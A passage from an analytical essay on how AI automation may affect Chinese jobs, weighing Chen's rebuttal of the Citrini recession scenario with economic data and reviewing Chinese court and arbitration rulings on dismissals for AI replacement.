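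His small surveys are consistent with this account. In early 2024, he asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, and they put jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys very unscientific, and they can't separate the effect of Wuhan from everything else that happened in those two years, including much better AI and a continuing shortage of good jobs for graduates. Officials may have first taken the problem seriously after Wuhan, but later events gave them many reasons to keep doing so.

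The state news agency Xinhua once compared opponents of self-driving cars to a sock knitter whose first reaction to a knitting machine is to smash it. But as complaints continued, ChinaTalk reports, state outlets increasingly treated fear of automation as a real problem for the government to address.

None of these accounts gives the number of drivers who lost work to Baidu in Wuhan. The episode is good evidence that officials fear displacement, but it only weakly suggests that much took place. The taxi company's own letter suggests that ride-hailing apps, which use human drivers, had done more damage.

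### Delivery vehicles and self-driving cars

The government may also have slowed automation in food delivery. An industry representative in Beijing told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles under government pressure to protect its millions of couriers. This is one unnamed person's account, and a company might also hold back because the vehicles are expensive or can't climb stairs.

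The government would have a good reason to apply such pressure. Many people, like Deng, the accountant turned courier, take up driving or delivery work after losing a better job. If machines take over this work, office workers who lose their jobs to AI will have one fewer kind of work to fall back on. Protecting it could also help keep the official unemployment rate down.

China's robotaxi industry continued after the freeze in Wuhan. In 2026, ChinaTalk described Apollo Go as the country's leading robotaxi service. China also leads in tests of autonomous cars, but a test car may not replace a driver, especially if someone still sits behind the wheel.

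Goldman Sachs forecasts that 90% of the cars sold in China in 2040 will have advanced self-driving technology. Most car buyers drive themselves and aren't paid for it, so automating their driving doesn't eliminate a job, and the forecast doesn't mean that 90% of drivers will lose theirs. It also covers only new cars, and older ones will stay on the road for years after 2040.

Taxi, delivery and lorry drivers will be affected when companies can run driverless vehicles and pay fewer people to supervise them than they used to pay to drive. That could happen long before 2040 in some cities, depending partly on the technology and partly on how many permits local officials are willing to issue. Officials in Wuhan have already seen the possible consequences of issuing permits quickly.

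## Could Citrini's spiral happen in China?

On 24 February 2026, two days after the Citrini note, the Chinese venture capitalist Bob Chen published a satire called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: The China Edition". In his 2028, US unemployment is 10.2%, as in the original, but China is almost unharmed, mostly thanks to things people used to complain about. Chen describes state offices that still work on paper, where staff come into meetings every ten minutes to top up the tea and nobody takes notes that an AI could read. Chen, a former macroeconomist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told ChinaTalk that there was some truth in the joke.

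Chen's serious claims cover most of the links in Citrini's loop:

- Fewer than 4% of China's 740 million workers, about 30 million people, do demanding office work in competitive private firms. Manufacturing employs over 120 million.
- Government bodies and state-owned companies employ many more office workers, but they resist AI.
- Chinese companies never took to subscription software, so they have no subscriptions to cancel.
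- Shopping and travel apps already charge low commissions, and they block outside AI agents that might undercut them.
- Households have been reducing their debts since 2022, so there are few risky loans to go bad.

The first claim matters most, because Citrini's spiral can't start unless a large group of well-paid people lose their income.

### Office workers and their pay

Chen's employment total is slightly too high. China had 725 million employed people at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). His figure for manufacturing, about 28% of output, is probably a little high too, since all of industry, including mines and power stations, made up just under 30% of GDP. Neither discrepancy affects his argument.

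His figure of 30 million office workers is harder to check because there is no official count. The Irish Times puts white-collar workers at a fifth of the Chinese workforce, which would be 145 million people. Some experts told ChinaTalk that about 50 million people are on a government-funded payroll. If all of those work in offices, about 65 million office workers are neither on a government payroll nor in Chen's 30 million. Some of them work for state-owned companies. Others must be bookkeepers, clerks and customer service staff in private firms, whose work Chen doesn't consider demanding enough to count. But the evidence of lost hiring in China is strongest for this kind of routine office work, so his figure leaves out many of the people most at risk.

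ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of Chinese workers do physical work, against 47% of Americans. It counted jobs that require someone to be physically present, which avoids having to decide who is a "true" office worker. By this test a tour guide does physical work but a travel agent doesn't, although both work in services. For China, ChinaTalk started with a research centre's count of more than 400 million manual workers in industry and services, 53% of the workforce, and added the 22% who farm, which gave a range of 70–75%. For the US, it added up official categories such as construction, transport and restaurant work, and then included shop assistants. The two calculations use different kinds of data, but that doesn't explain a gap as wide as 25 points.

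A slump can hurt even people whose physical work protects them from software. In Citrini's note, the trouble spreads when office workers stop spending. A chatbot can't replace a cook in Shanghai, but he can still lose his job if the programmers upstairs stop buying lunch.

The damage depends on how much office workers earn. Professional and technical staff at larger Chinese firms earned 155,491 yuan on average in 2025, nearly twice as much as production workers, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. If Chen's 30 million earn that much, their pay comes to 4.7 trillion yuan, or 3.3% of GDP. Total wages were about 34.5 trillion yuan, based on the per-person figure in the bureau's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*. Chen's 4% of workers would then earn about 13.5% of all wages, though the true share is probably lower because smaller firms pay less. These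 shares are far below those in Citrini's American scenario, in which office workers hold half of all jobs and account for 75% of discretionary spending.

### State offices and made-to-order software

Chen is less convincing when he says that AI can't get into state offices. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by the end of 2025 they were writing more than 80% of their speeches and meeting reports with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The Gulf Times reported that executives of state-owned companies said on state television in March that AI would cause major restructuring in their organisations. Official claims about the rest of the economy also contradict his picture of "glacial" progress. Xinhua puts AI adoption in key industries above 80%, although a company might count as an adopter after automating very little.

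But an office can use AI without dismissing anyone. Many civil servants and teachers hold posts within a fixed government quota, with almost complete job security. jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* says that many public jobs already looked like job programmes to its writer, a self-described shallow observer. The government is reluctant to cut them because it wants social stability. Chen's conclusion that these workers are safe is therefore more reliable than his reason for it. Even so, ChinaTalk reports that money problems have led the civil service to hire less and outsource more, which doesn't help graduates who hope for a state job.

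Private companies are under political pressure too. A senior manager at a big financial technology company told Reuters that private firms would have to tolerate "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs. This makes lost sales less likely to lead to further job cuts, a crucial step in the loop.

The claim about software is half right. Chinese companies like to have custom software installed on their own machines, so they can't set off the chain of cancelled licences that hits ServiceNow in the note. But China still has a large software industry, whose revenue grew by 13.2% to 15.5 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the statistics bureau's communiqué. Developers write that custom code, and coding agents can do more and more of the work. Chen admits this in his satire, in which suppliers use AI to undercut each other and dismiss "plenty of developers", while the people who install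 the software and attend clients' meetings keep their jobs.

He also jokes that shells rarely land in the same crater twice, meaning that office workers who kept their jobs during the pandemic have already adapted. This is his weakest argument, because someone who kept a job through the bad economy of 2022 may still do work that an AI agent can take over in 2027.

He may well be right about shopping apps, but it matters little. The cheaper purchases in Citrini's story hurt companies and help customers, so their absence from China wouldn't protect demand much.

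### Debt and savings

In Citrini's scenario, the recession turns into a financial crisis when people with good credit records can't pay their mortgages. Chen is right that Chinese households have become cautious borrowers. Their consumer loans, which include mortgages, fell by 0.5 trillion yuan in 2025 to 58.2 trillion. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) reports that household credit growth fell to a record low of 1.1% that November and families kept paying off mortgages early.

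The debt still stands at 58.2 trillion yuan, though, or about 42% of China's GDP. The $13 trillion of mortgages in Citrini's note is about 40% of US GDP, and Americans also have other consumer debt, so they still owe more. But Chen's phrase "already deleveraged" makes Chinese families sound safer than they are. By mid-2026, house prices had fallen by more than a fifth from their peak, so a family that loses its income might not be able to repay its loan by selling the flat.

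Savings are a better reason for confidence. Chinese households had 167 trillion yuan in the bank at the end of 2025, 9.7% more than a year earlier and almost three times their consumer loans. That is about 119,000 yuan per person, enough for four years of average spending. Rich families own much of it, and many people have almost no savings. Still, many middle-class families could support a jobless son or daughter for longer than the two or three quarters that American professionals can get by in Citrini's scenario.

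The same caution also reduces demand. As Rhodium Group points out, money that a family uses to pay off its mortgage early isn't spent in shops or restaurants. Low debt makes a banking crisis less likely, but China achieved it partly through weak spending, which is the problem that starts Citrini's spiral.

### Spending in 2026

A given percentage fall in household spending would do less damage to China's GDP than to America's, because household consumption makes up a smaller share of China's economy. It was only 39% of China's GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 59% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to CSIS (2025), a US think tank. The Irish Times puts consumption at "just over half" of the Chinese economy and almost 70% of the US economy, but the Chinese figure presumably includes government consumption, while the US figure covers households alone. The gap in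 household consumption is therefore wider than the newspaper's figures suggest.

However, Chinese spending was already weak before AI agents could have caused much of a shock. Xinhua reported in *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026) that retail sales of consumer goods grew by 1% in the first ten months of 2026 and by only 0.4% in October. Services grew faster, by 4.9%. Yet the economy as a whole grew by 4.6% in the first nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

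China's income figures don't fit ghost GDP, although fast growth with weak shopping may look like it. Real income per person rose by 4.4% in those nine months, nearly as fast as GDP. In the first half of the year, wages grew by 5.3%, slightly faster than household income as a whole, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in the First Half of 2026*. The money is reaching households, at least on average, and they are saving more of it. They spent 64.6% of their income in the first half of 2026, down from 65.5% a year earlier.

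Chan and Fu attribute some of this caution to the fall in house prices and some to fear of losing a job. Because of that fear, AI could hurt demand in China without replacing many people. If office workers read about layoffs elsewhere and decide to save more, shops lose sales even though the workers' own wages haven't fallen.

Falling prices were once a common argument that China's economy was weak, but that argument is now much weaker. Factory prices fell by 2.6% in 2025 and consumer prices didn't rise. By October 2026, factory prices were up 5.7% on the year and consumer prices 0.7%, according to Xinhua's *China's consumer prices maintain mild recovery in October* (2026). But these increases don't reflect strong consumer demand. Petrol cost 22.4% more than a year earlier, and demand from the AI industry helped to push up the price of data storage equipment by 45.4%, while food got cheaper.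 Yicai Global's *China's PPI-CPI Gap Widens in October Amid Rising Factory Prices* (2026) attributes the slowdown in consumer price inflation to weak demand. Companies that pay more for energy and parts but can't charge their customers more have a reason to cut other costs, including staff.

### The safety net

A worker who loses a job in China gets less help than one in most rich countries. In The Korea Times (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey puts China's public social spending at about 10% of GDP, less than half the OECD average. Families pay a large share of their medical costs themselves. The hukou system puts hundreds of millions of migrants at a disadvantage by tying many public services to a person's official place of residence.

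About 249 million people had unemployment insurance at the end of 2025, roughly half the number working in China's towns and cities. Frey says that only a fairly small share of the jobless receive benefits, and that the system was meant for people who lose work in a downturn and get it back later. The minimum living allowance, a basic payment for the poor, went to 5.95 million city residents, compared with about 25 million urban unemployed. ChinaTalk reports that gig workers, the self-employed and rural residents have no access to many kinds of welfare. An office worker who starts delivering food may therefore lose insurance as well as pay.

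The way China pays for social insurance may also encourage automation. On top of a worker's pay, employers typically contribute 16% of it for pensions, 6% for medical insurance and 5–12% for a housing fund, none of which they owe for an AI agent. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that companies try to avoid these costs by using interns, outsourcing and more AI.

Frey thinks the thin safety net is making China slow its own use of AI, because the government can't promise displaced workers that they will be all right. He contrasts this with industrialising England, where parishes had to support the poor. Counties that spent more per head on poor relief had fewer riots, according to research he cites. Scanlon also expects worries about stability to slow adoption. If they are right, the weak safety net would make the spiral worse once it started, but it also makes officials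 less willing to let companies start it.

Mass layoffs would cost China's government less in direct taxes than America's, because individual income tax brings in under 10% of China's tax revenue, compared with about 40% in the US. But most of Beijing's revenue comes from taxes on consumption and companies, which would bring in less if people stopped buying things. The government already spent about 7.1 trillion yuan more than it collected in 2025, or 5% of GDP. It could probably borrow more, but Xi has criticised "welfarism" for making people lazy, so the money might not go to households.

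### Exports and other countries' patience

So far, foreign customers have made up for cautious Chinese ones. Net exports provided 1.6 of the 5 percentage points of growth in 2025. In October 2026, exports were 35.2% higher than a year earlier, and the trade surplus for the first ten months reached $1.04 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *China's October Exports Jump 35.2% as Household Demand Stays Weak* (2026). Much of this export strength is due to AI. AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026) describes an "AI-driven export boom" that should protect overall growth into 2027. For now, AI is adding more to demand for Chinese goods than it visibly takes away through lost jobs.

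The boom helps some workers much more than others. In 2025, China's exports of computer chips rose by 27.4% in value and its car exports by 22%, while exports of toys fell by 12.1% and shoes by 10.8%. Sewing and packing usually take more workers per yuan of sales than chipmaking does.

Other countries may also stop buying Chinese goods. Rhodium Group argues that China's trade surplus "steals growth from others". Exports to the US fell by 19.5% in 2025, but exporters sold more to South-East Asia, Europe and India, and total exports still grew by 6.1%. Making up for lost sales would be much harder if several markets restricted Chinese imports at once.

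This is also the biggest weakness in Chen's story. He imagines a severe recession in the US and says that it probably reaches China mainly through Chinese people who own American shares. But exports were worth 19% of China's GDP in 2025, so the recession could also spread through trade, even if AI replaced no Chinese workers. If Americans lost their jobs as in the Citrini note, they would buy fewer Chinese phones and sofas, and so would people in countries that depend on American customers. Sales of AI hardware might hold up, since companies in the note keep buying AI during the slump, but furniture factories would lose orders.

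### Will ageing make room?

The government's case for automation is that China will soon have too few workers. Xuenan Cao of San Francisco Bay University told Chan and Fu that by 2050 China will probably have fewer than two people of working age for every pensioner, while the US will have more than 2.5. "Automation could partially offset a shrinking workforce," she said, which would make it less of a threat.

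The number of employed people fell by 9.35 million in 2025, the second annual decline in a row, according to *China* (2026) by TrendForce, a data service that republishes official figures. At that pace, the workforce would shrink by 70 million in seven and a half years, which matches Citi's estimate of the number of jobs AI could put at risk. If AI took that long to replace those jobs, there could in theory be about one departing worker for every lost job. If it took two years, as in Citrini's scenario, the workforce would shrink by only 19 million, and departures would not offset the other 51 million lost jobs.

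Even the slower case works only in theory, because the people who leave aren't the ones AI replaces, and a farmer's retirement doesn't open up a job for an accounting graduate. Urban employment still rose by 1.9 million in 2025, according to TrendForce, so the whole decline took place in the countryside, where some villagers retired and others moved to the city.

School enrolments show that the shortage of young workers is still far off, so large numbers of young Chinese will be competing with AI for jobs over the next ten years. In 2025, about 17.2 million pupils finished junior secondary school, usually at about 15, and a larger group of 18.5 million started it, at about 12. The younger group will reach its early twenties around 2035. Only 14.6 million children started primary school in 2025, so the number of young people looking for a first job should fall sharply by about 2040. The 7.9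 million babies born that year won't be of graduate age until 2047.

The statistics bureau doesn't describe a shortage either. Wang (2026), a senior official there, called China's labour supply plentiful in January, with 851 million people aged 16 to 59. The ageing argument supports developing robots that can farm, build and look after old people, since older workers are leaving those jobs or an older population will need them. But it gives little reason to expect that office automation will do no harm before 2035.

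### The spending formula with Chinese figures

The formula used earlier for Citrini's scenario can show how much these conditions matter. It starts with 5% of national income moving from wages to profits, which would be a severe shock for China. If the 70 million jobs Citi considers at risk pay 106,080 yuan a year, the average in larger firms, their wages total 7.4 trillion yuan, or 5.3% of GDP.

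The first loss of demand is again 5 times the gap between the share of income that workers spend and the share that owners spend. Chinese households had an average disposable income of 43,377 yuan per person in 2025 and spent 29,476 yuan, or 68%. City residents spent 63% and rural residents 83%. No comparable figure exists for company owners, so the table still uses 30% for them unless otherwise noted.

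The last column adds the later rounds of the spiral. In each round, firms move one yuan from wages to profits for every yuan of spending that disappears. All results are percentages of GDP.

| Assumption | First loss of demand | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| American example: workers spend 90% | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Chinese workers spend 68%, the national average | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| They spend 63%, like city residents | 1.7 | 2.5 |
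| They spend 83%, like rural residents | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| They spend 68%, and owners spend nothing | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| They spend 68%, and all households save five points more | 4.1 | 6.6 |

With average Chinese spending habits, the total loss is less than half as large as in the American example, because people who already save a third of their income have less spending to cut. If the 3.1% loss were spread over two years, it would take about 1.5 points a year off growth. Official growth would slow from 4.6% to around 3%, which would be painful but not a recession. Rhodium Group doubts the official figures, and argued in December 2025 that China would need stronger domestic demand to grow by more than 2% in 2026. If growth is really that low, the same shock would leave almost no growth.

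The city residents' figure is the best guide to what office workers spend, and the rural figure is closer for low-paid migrants. A yuan of lost income therefore reduces spending more when a factory worker loses it than when a programmer does. This weakens Chen's idea that 120 million manufacturing jobs protect China, especially as robots have so far done the most harm to workers with little education.

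The worst result in the table occurs if owners neither spend nor invest their extra profits, which more than triples the loss. This is plausible, since private investment fell by 6.4% in 2025. But the state owns many large companies and could order them to invest. Extra investment worth 3.4% of GDP would cancel the first loss in that row, although China already has more factories than its own customers need.

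Fear of layoffs can reduce demand as much as the layoffs themselves. If every household saved five more yuan out of each hundred, demand would fall by about 2.2% of GDP, more than the 1.9% from the lost wages. The real effect might be larger, because the household survey behind these figures probably misses some income. Total consumption in the survey is only about 30% of GDP, well below the 39% in the national accounts, which suggests that it undercounts income as well.

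The table also assumes that Chinese companies cut wages as readily as American ones. If political pressure made them cut wages by only half a yuan for each yuan of lost spending, the total in the second row would be 2.3% instead of 3.1%. Exports could cover that if China's surplus in goods, which was about 6% of GDP in 2025, grew by nearly two-fifths. The surplus grew by a fifth in 2025 alone, but foreign governments may not accept a much larger one.

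### A squeeze on newcomers

None of these results looks like Citrini's crash if the change is slow. Spread over twenty years, the 1.9% loss would reduce demand by about 0.1% of GDP a year, too little to notice in the growth figures. China's large firms also seem more likely to shrink their workforces slowly. Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, told Reuters that AI will probably reduce their need to hire, but that she expects them to be careful about dismissing staff.

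Such a squeeze could hurt millions of people without causing a recession. Suppose AI keeps a tenth of each year's 12.7 million graduates out of professional work, and they take service jobs instead. At larger firms, professional jobs pay on average about 75,600 yuan a year more than service jobs. The first 1.27 million graduates would therefore lose 96 billion yuan a year, or 0.07% of GDP. This overstates the loss, because beginners earn less than the average. After ten years, 12.7 million people would have worse jobs than they had trained for, but their lost pay would be only about 0.7% of GDP.

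The graduates in this example wouldn't set off Citrini's financial crisis. They haven't had a professional salary, so few have a mortgage that depends on one. Many can live with their parents, whose savings would pay for some of what they can't afford. The graduates would also count as employed, which would keep the official unemployment rate low.

Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects something like this, with automation pushing wages down and youth unemployment up. She told the Gulf Times that the population couldn't cope with the shock without some kind of universal basic income. That seems too strong for a slow squeeze, which families could absorb for years. But they would have to spend their savings on adult children, who would be less likely to buy a home in a country that already has too many empty flats.

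## Can a Chinese employer dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

A Chinese employer usually can't dismiss someone because AI can do the job, at least when it dismisses people one at a time. Employers need a legal reason to end a labour contract, and arbitrators and judges in several cities have decided that replacement by AI doesn't qualify. But the workers who won these cases got a larger payout rather than their old jobs, and the rulings don't help graduates whom companies no longer hire.

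American employers have much more freedom to dismiss people. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that most US jobs are "at will", which means a company can dismiss someone for no reason, but not because of race, sex or a few other prohibited grounds. In Citrini's note, ServiceNow can cut staff at once, but a Chinese equivalent would first have to find legal grounds.

### The rule on changed circumstances

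Companies that replace workers with AI have mostly relied on Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law. It allows dismissal when three conditions hold:

- There has been a material change in the "objective circumstances" behind the contract.
- The change has made the contract impossible to perform.
- The employer has discussed changing the contract with the worker, and they couldn't agree.

The employer must also give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages, and it owes severance, normally one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, Article 87 doubles the severance.

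The third condition requires an employer to look for a way to keep the worker, such as a different post or training, before dismissing them. Discussing how much severance to pay doesn't meet this condition.

Beijing's high court and labour arbitration commission explained the first two conditions in joint guidance in April 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the change must be one that neither side could foresee when they signed the contract. It must also make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so costly or unfair that the contract loses its purpose. Natural disasters qualify, and so do changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production.

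### Liu, the map data collector

Liu started at a Beijing technology company in July 2009 and collected map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection led by AI and closed the whole navigation products department, where he worked. It dismissed him at the end of that year under Article 40(3). Taylor Wessing reports that the company couldn't prove it had talked with him about changing his contract, and none of the published accounts mentions another job for him.

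Liu won 791,815 yuan (about $114,000), according to Stephen G.'s ChinaTalk article *China on AI Job Loss*. Liu had worked for his employer for fifteen and a half years, so if the award was double severance, it came to 31 months' pay at about 25,500 yuan a month.

Scanlon calls the decision a court ruling, while Stephen G. describes an arbitration. Arbitrators made the decision, and two courts upheld it. Liu went to arbitration first, as Chinese workers normally must, and won. The company then sued and lost, and lost its appeal, as both Taylor Wessing and L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026) explain. The city's labour bureau published the dispute on 26 December 2025 as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of the year, and the reasoning that Beijing Daily reported that day was the arbitration commission's.

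### Zhou, who checked the work of AI

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), he matched users' questions with language models and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy. The company later gave this work to language models.

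The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, a pay cut of 40%. *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) describes the move as a demotion from team leader to a general operations role. Zhou refused, and the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. He took the dispute to arbitration and won. The company sued in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published its ruling on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day.

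The judges found that nothing comparable to a relocation or merger had happened, and that the company hadn't shown the contract was impossible to perform. They also ruled that a job with such a large pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the further point that the company wasn't shrinking or in financial difficulty.

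ChinaTalk puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, which is less than the company's offer. Zhou probably got this on top of the first sum, since eHangzhou writes that the arbitrators supported his claim for "additional compensation". Both amounts still look large, because Zhou had worked there for less than three years and ordinary severance on his monthly salary would have been 75,000 yuan at most. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

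### Whose choice is AI?

The Beijing and Hangzhou decisions depend on a distinction between what happens to a company and what it decides to do. A company can't refuse to move when a new law closes its site, but it can decide whether to buy an AI system. The Beijing arbitrators called the switch to AI a voluntary step to stay competitive. They said the company was passing the normal risks of new technology on to Liu by using the switch as grounds for dismissal.

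One objection is that competition may leave a company little choice. If all its rivals collect map data with AI, a company that keeps its human collectors may lose its customers and then have to dismiss everyone. According to L&E Global, the Beijing appeal court answered that markets and technology always change and a company should expect this in the normal course of business.

That describes business risk reasonably well, but it stretches the meaning of "foreseeable". Hardly anyone who signed a contract in 2009 could have predicted that AI would collect map data fifteen years later. If it's enough to foresee that technology will change somehow, no invention could count as a material change. The argument is more convincing as a rule about who should pay. The company chooses the technology and keeps the profits, so it should bear the cost to the people it no longer needs. A Xinhua commentary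 that Sheehan translates makes this argument too.

### Guangzhou and Yantai

A Guangzhou court took a less absolute view in June 2026. Wei had been a graphic designer at a technology company for more than three years when it abolished his post, saying AI could do the work. The company paid him about 41,000 yuan, including a month's wages in place of notice, and the courts made it pay another 35,000.

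The judge, Chen Shiyuan, told Workers' Daily, the official trade union newspaper, that one "cannot generalise" about AI and material change. Judges must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They must also ask whether the job has permanently disappeared, with no way to keep the worker through training or a transfer. An employer could pass that test, at least in theory.

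Wei's employer damaged its own case by saying it had offered him a new post as an all-round designer. It had no proof of the offer, and the claim showed that it still needed designers. In Southern Metropolis Daily, Chen advised workers to keep evidence of any reorganisation and of what the company says in talks with them.

The newest ruling comes from Yantai, in Shandong province, where the intermediate court publicised a similar case in November. Kang had been a company's cashier since 2015 and had an open-ended contract. In September 2024 the company told Kang that a smarter finance system had made the post unnecessary and that Kang wasn't suited to any of the company's vacancies. According to the local news site Shuimu, the company had decided Kang was unsuitable before their talks began, and said during them that it would "not push forward" with a transfer. The court awarded Kang a further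 78,000 yuan.

The Yantai judges also wanted evidence that the software had caused the job loss. The company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had made its decision, but not that the new system made a cashier unnecessary, and other people in the finance department were still working. The company's trade union had also objected to the dismissal in writing, which was unusually bold given that company unions in China are often closer to a personnel department, according to ChinaTalk.

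None of the four employers proved that it had made a serious attempt to keep the worker. Liu's and Wei's employers couldn't prove any real discussion of other work, Zhou's offered a 40% pay cut, and Kang's had made up its mind in advance. A harder case would be one in which the worker refuses an offer of training and a similar job at similar pay. The company would probably still lose under the Beijing reasoning, because its use of AI was a choice, but it might have a chance in Guangzhou.

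### What a model case binds

A model case doesn't formally bind other judges, and the publisher of the Beijing case wasn't a court. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called the decisions "a significant precedent", and Scanlon goes too far by comparing model cases to *stare decisis*, the principle that courts in countries such as the US must follow earlier rulings by higher courts. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that arbitrators in the city would use the Beijing case as a reference, and that it could influence other provinces, especially in the north.

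Model cases get their influence from the officials who select them. Daum told ChinaTalk that police, prosecutors and courts are supposed to look for cases with "educational value". Party committees supervise the courts, and lower judges try to anticipate what their superiors want. When officials publicize a case, other judges can see which outcome those officials prefer. The president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, also likes to announce policy through such cases because formal interpretations take much longer to write, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*. The court helped issue nearly two dozen sets of them in the last two months of 2025.

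The wording also spreads. In Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, part of a series on workers' rights, experts recommended "consultation, reassignment and training" to protect workers' "professional dignity". The judge in the Yantai case advised the same three steps in the same order, and also used the phrase "professional dignity".

This selection makes it impossible to tell how often workers win. All four publicised cases about AI ended in the worker's favour, but officials would hardly have publicised one the worker lost. Officials can also hide cases they dislike. ChinaTalk reports that more than 11 million judgments disappeared from the national online database in three months of 2021. The publicised cases are good evidence of what the authorities want employers to believe, but weaker evidence of what happens in an ordinary dispute.

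### Other ways to cut staff

Article 36 of the same law allows an employer and a worker to end a contract by agreement. The rulings strengthen the worker's bargaining position, because someone who can credibly threaten to claim double severance won't settle for much less. But workers who don't know about the rulings, or who need a good reference, may accept the first offer.

Companies can also make collective redundancies under Article 41, which lists major technological innovation among the permitted reasons. Oddly, this might make it legally easier for a company to dismiss twenty translators because of AI than to dismiss one. A June Reuters report in The Manila Times says companies need government approval to cut more than 10% of their staff. The text of the law instead requires an employer that wants to dismiss 20 people, or 10% of a smaller workforce, to explain its plan to the union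 or the staff 30 days ahead and report it to the labour bureau. In practice this may come close to approval, if officials who dislike a plan can delay it.

A company can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. It can let a fixed-term contract expire or leave a post empty when someone resigns. It can also hire through a labour dispatch agency, which is then the worker's legal employer, or give the work to an outside supplier. The music platforms that got rid of their song sorters, for example, had used contractors. Stephen G. writes that Chinese firms often get around the rules on dismissal in these ways.

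These options help to explain the "quiet" layoffs that Reuters described in June 2026. Dismissing someone under Article 40(3) is legally risky, and mass redundancies attract the attention of officials and journalists. Small cuts and unfilled vacancies, like those the Alibaba engineer described, avoid both problems. Some companies also measure how many tokens (the units of text an AI model processes) each employee uses, to see who is adopting AI fast enough. Employers might also use these figures to argue that someone is incompetent, which is a separate ground for dismissal, but only after training or a transfer has failed.

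### Pressure from the labour ministry

The labour ministry has also told companies, especially technology firms with young workforces, not to dismiss people as they adopt AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report on 28 May that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Ka Sing Chan cites the report in *China's job-first policy risks blunting AI gains*, a Reuters opinion column from June. A private instruction like this gives workers no right they could use in court, but it may influence a large company more than a ruling about one cashier, because the company depends on officials for permits, contracts and goodwill. The State Council did not issue its guidelines on AI and employment until October.

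Company leaders have become more careful about how they discuss automation. Richard Liu, the founder of the online retailer JD.com, promised to "do everything possible to safeguard" its 900,000 workers from automation. Chan points out that a year earlier Liu had boasted that robots had replaced 90% of the people at a sorting centre in Beijing. Liu could keep his promise even as robots replace sorters, because JD.com's total workforce has more than doubled in five years and a growing company can move people to other work much more easily than a shrinking one.

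### What the rules cost employers

How far the rules protect workers also depends on how many of them use their rights. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state has neither the capacity nor, "frankly, the interest" to enforce its labour laws rigorously. In comments that Stephen G. collected, users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu said most people avoid arbitration because it is tedious and because future employers may hold it against them. This would matter to someone like Zhou, who is 35 and also has the "curse of 35" to worry about. Sheehan never heard of anyone suing an employer when he worked in Chinese companies, but a friend told him that such cases are common and that workers often win.

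Suppose an employee has worked for ten years and earns 10,000 yuan a month, and the company pays about 12,700 yuan a month including pension, medical and housing contributions. Ordinary severance is 100,000 yuan, so if AI does the job for almost nothing, the company recovers this in about eight months. Double severance is 200,000 yuan, which takes about 16 months to recover. If only one in five dismissed workers claims and wins double severance, the average cost is 120,000 yuan per worker, or about nine and a half months of savings.

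The penalty therefore delays the employer's gain but rarely cancels it. It also protects the newest employees least, because they are the cheapest to dismiss. Double severance for someone with one year's service is just 20,000 yuan, less than the employer saves in two months.

### Does protection slow AI, or buy time?

Chan argues that China's large companies won't gain as much from AI as Western rivals that can make sweeping cuts. Scanlon also expects worries about jobs to slow adoption. Friedman sees a contradiction in the policy, since a government that wants to dominate AI can't be shocked when companies use it to replace workers.

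Chan's best evidence is the steady fall in JD.com's revenue per employee since 2021, but that decline began long before these rulings, while the company was hiring heavily, so it doesn't show what job protection costs. The rulings don't stop employers from using AI. Liu's employer kept its automated mapping and Kang's kept its finance software, and each had to pay more to the person it replaced. Political pressure could cost companies more if it makes them keep thousands of people with little to do, but there are no figures for that yet.

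Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the rulings as a way to slow the change for a while, and adds that "maybe that's enough". The worked example suggests that the law alone would delay each job loss by months, but the shortage of young workers that might make room for automation is more than ten years away. Delay still has some value, because gradual layoffs give people more time to find other work, and employees who feel safe have less reason to stop spending.

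Much of the harm falls on people who don't have an employment contract. A company that can't easily dismiss its accountants can stop hiring new ones, and Zhang Dandan thinks Chinese employers are already doing this. Stricter dismissal rules strengthen this incentive, so the policy may protect older workers' jobs partly by leaving fewer for young people.

The law would also protect workers least in a slump. Article 41 allows redundancies when a business is in serious difficulty, and the Hangzhou judges mentioned that Zhou's employer was not. Chinese law therefore makes the first layoffs in Citrini's spiral harder, but a company that had lost its customers would have legal grounds for the later ones.

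## What has Beijing decided to do about AI and jobs?

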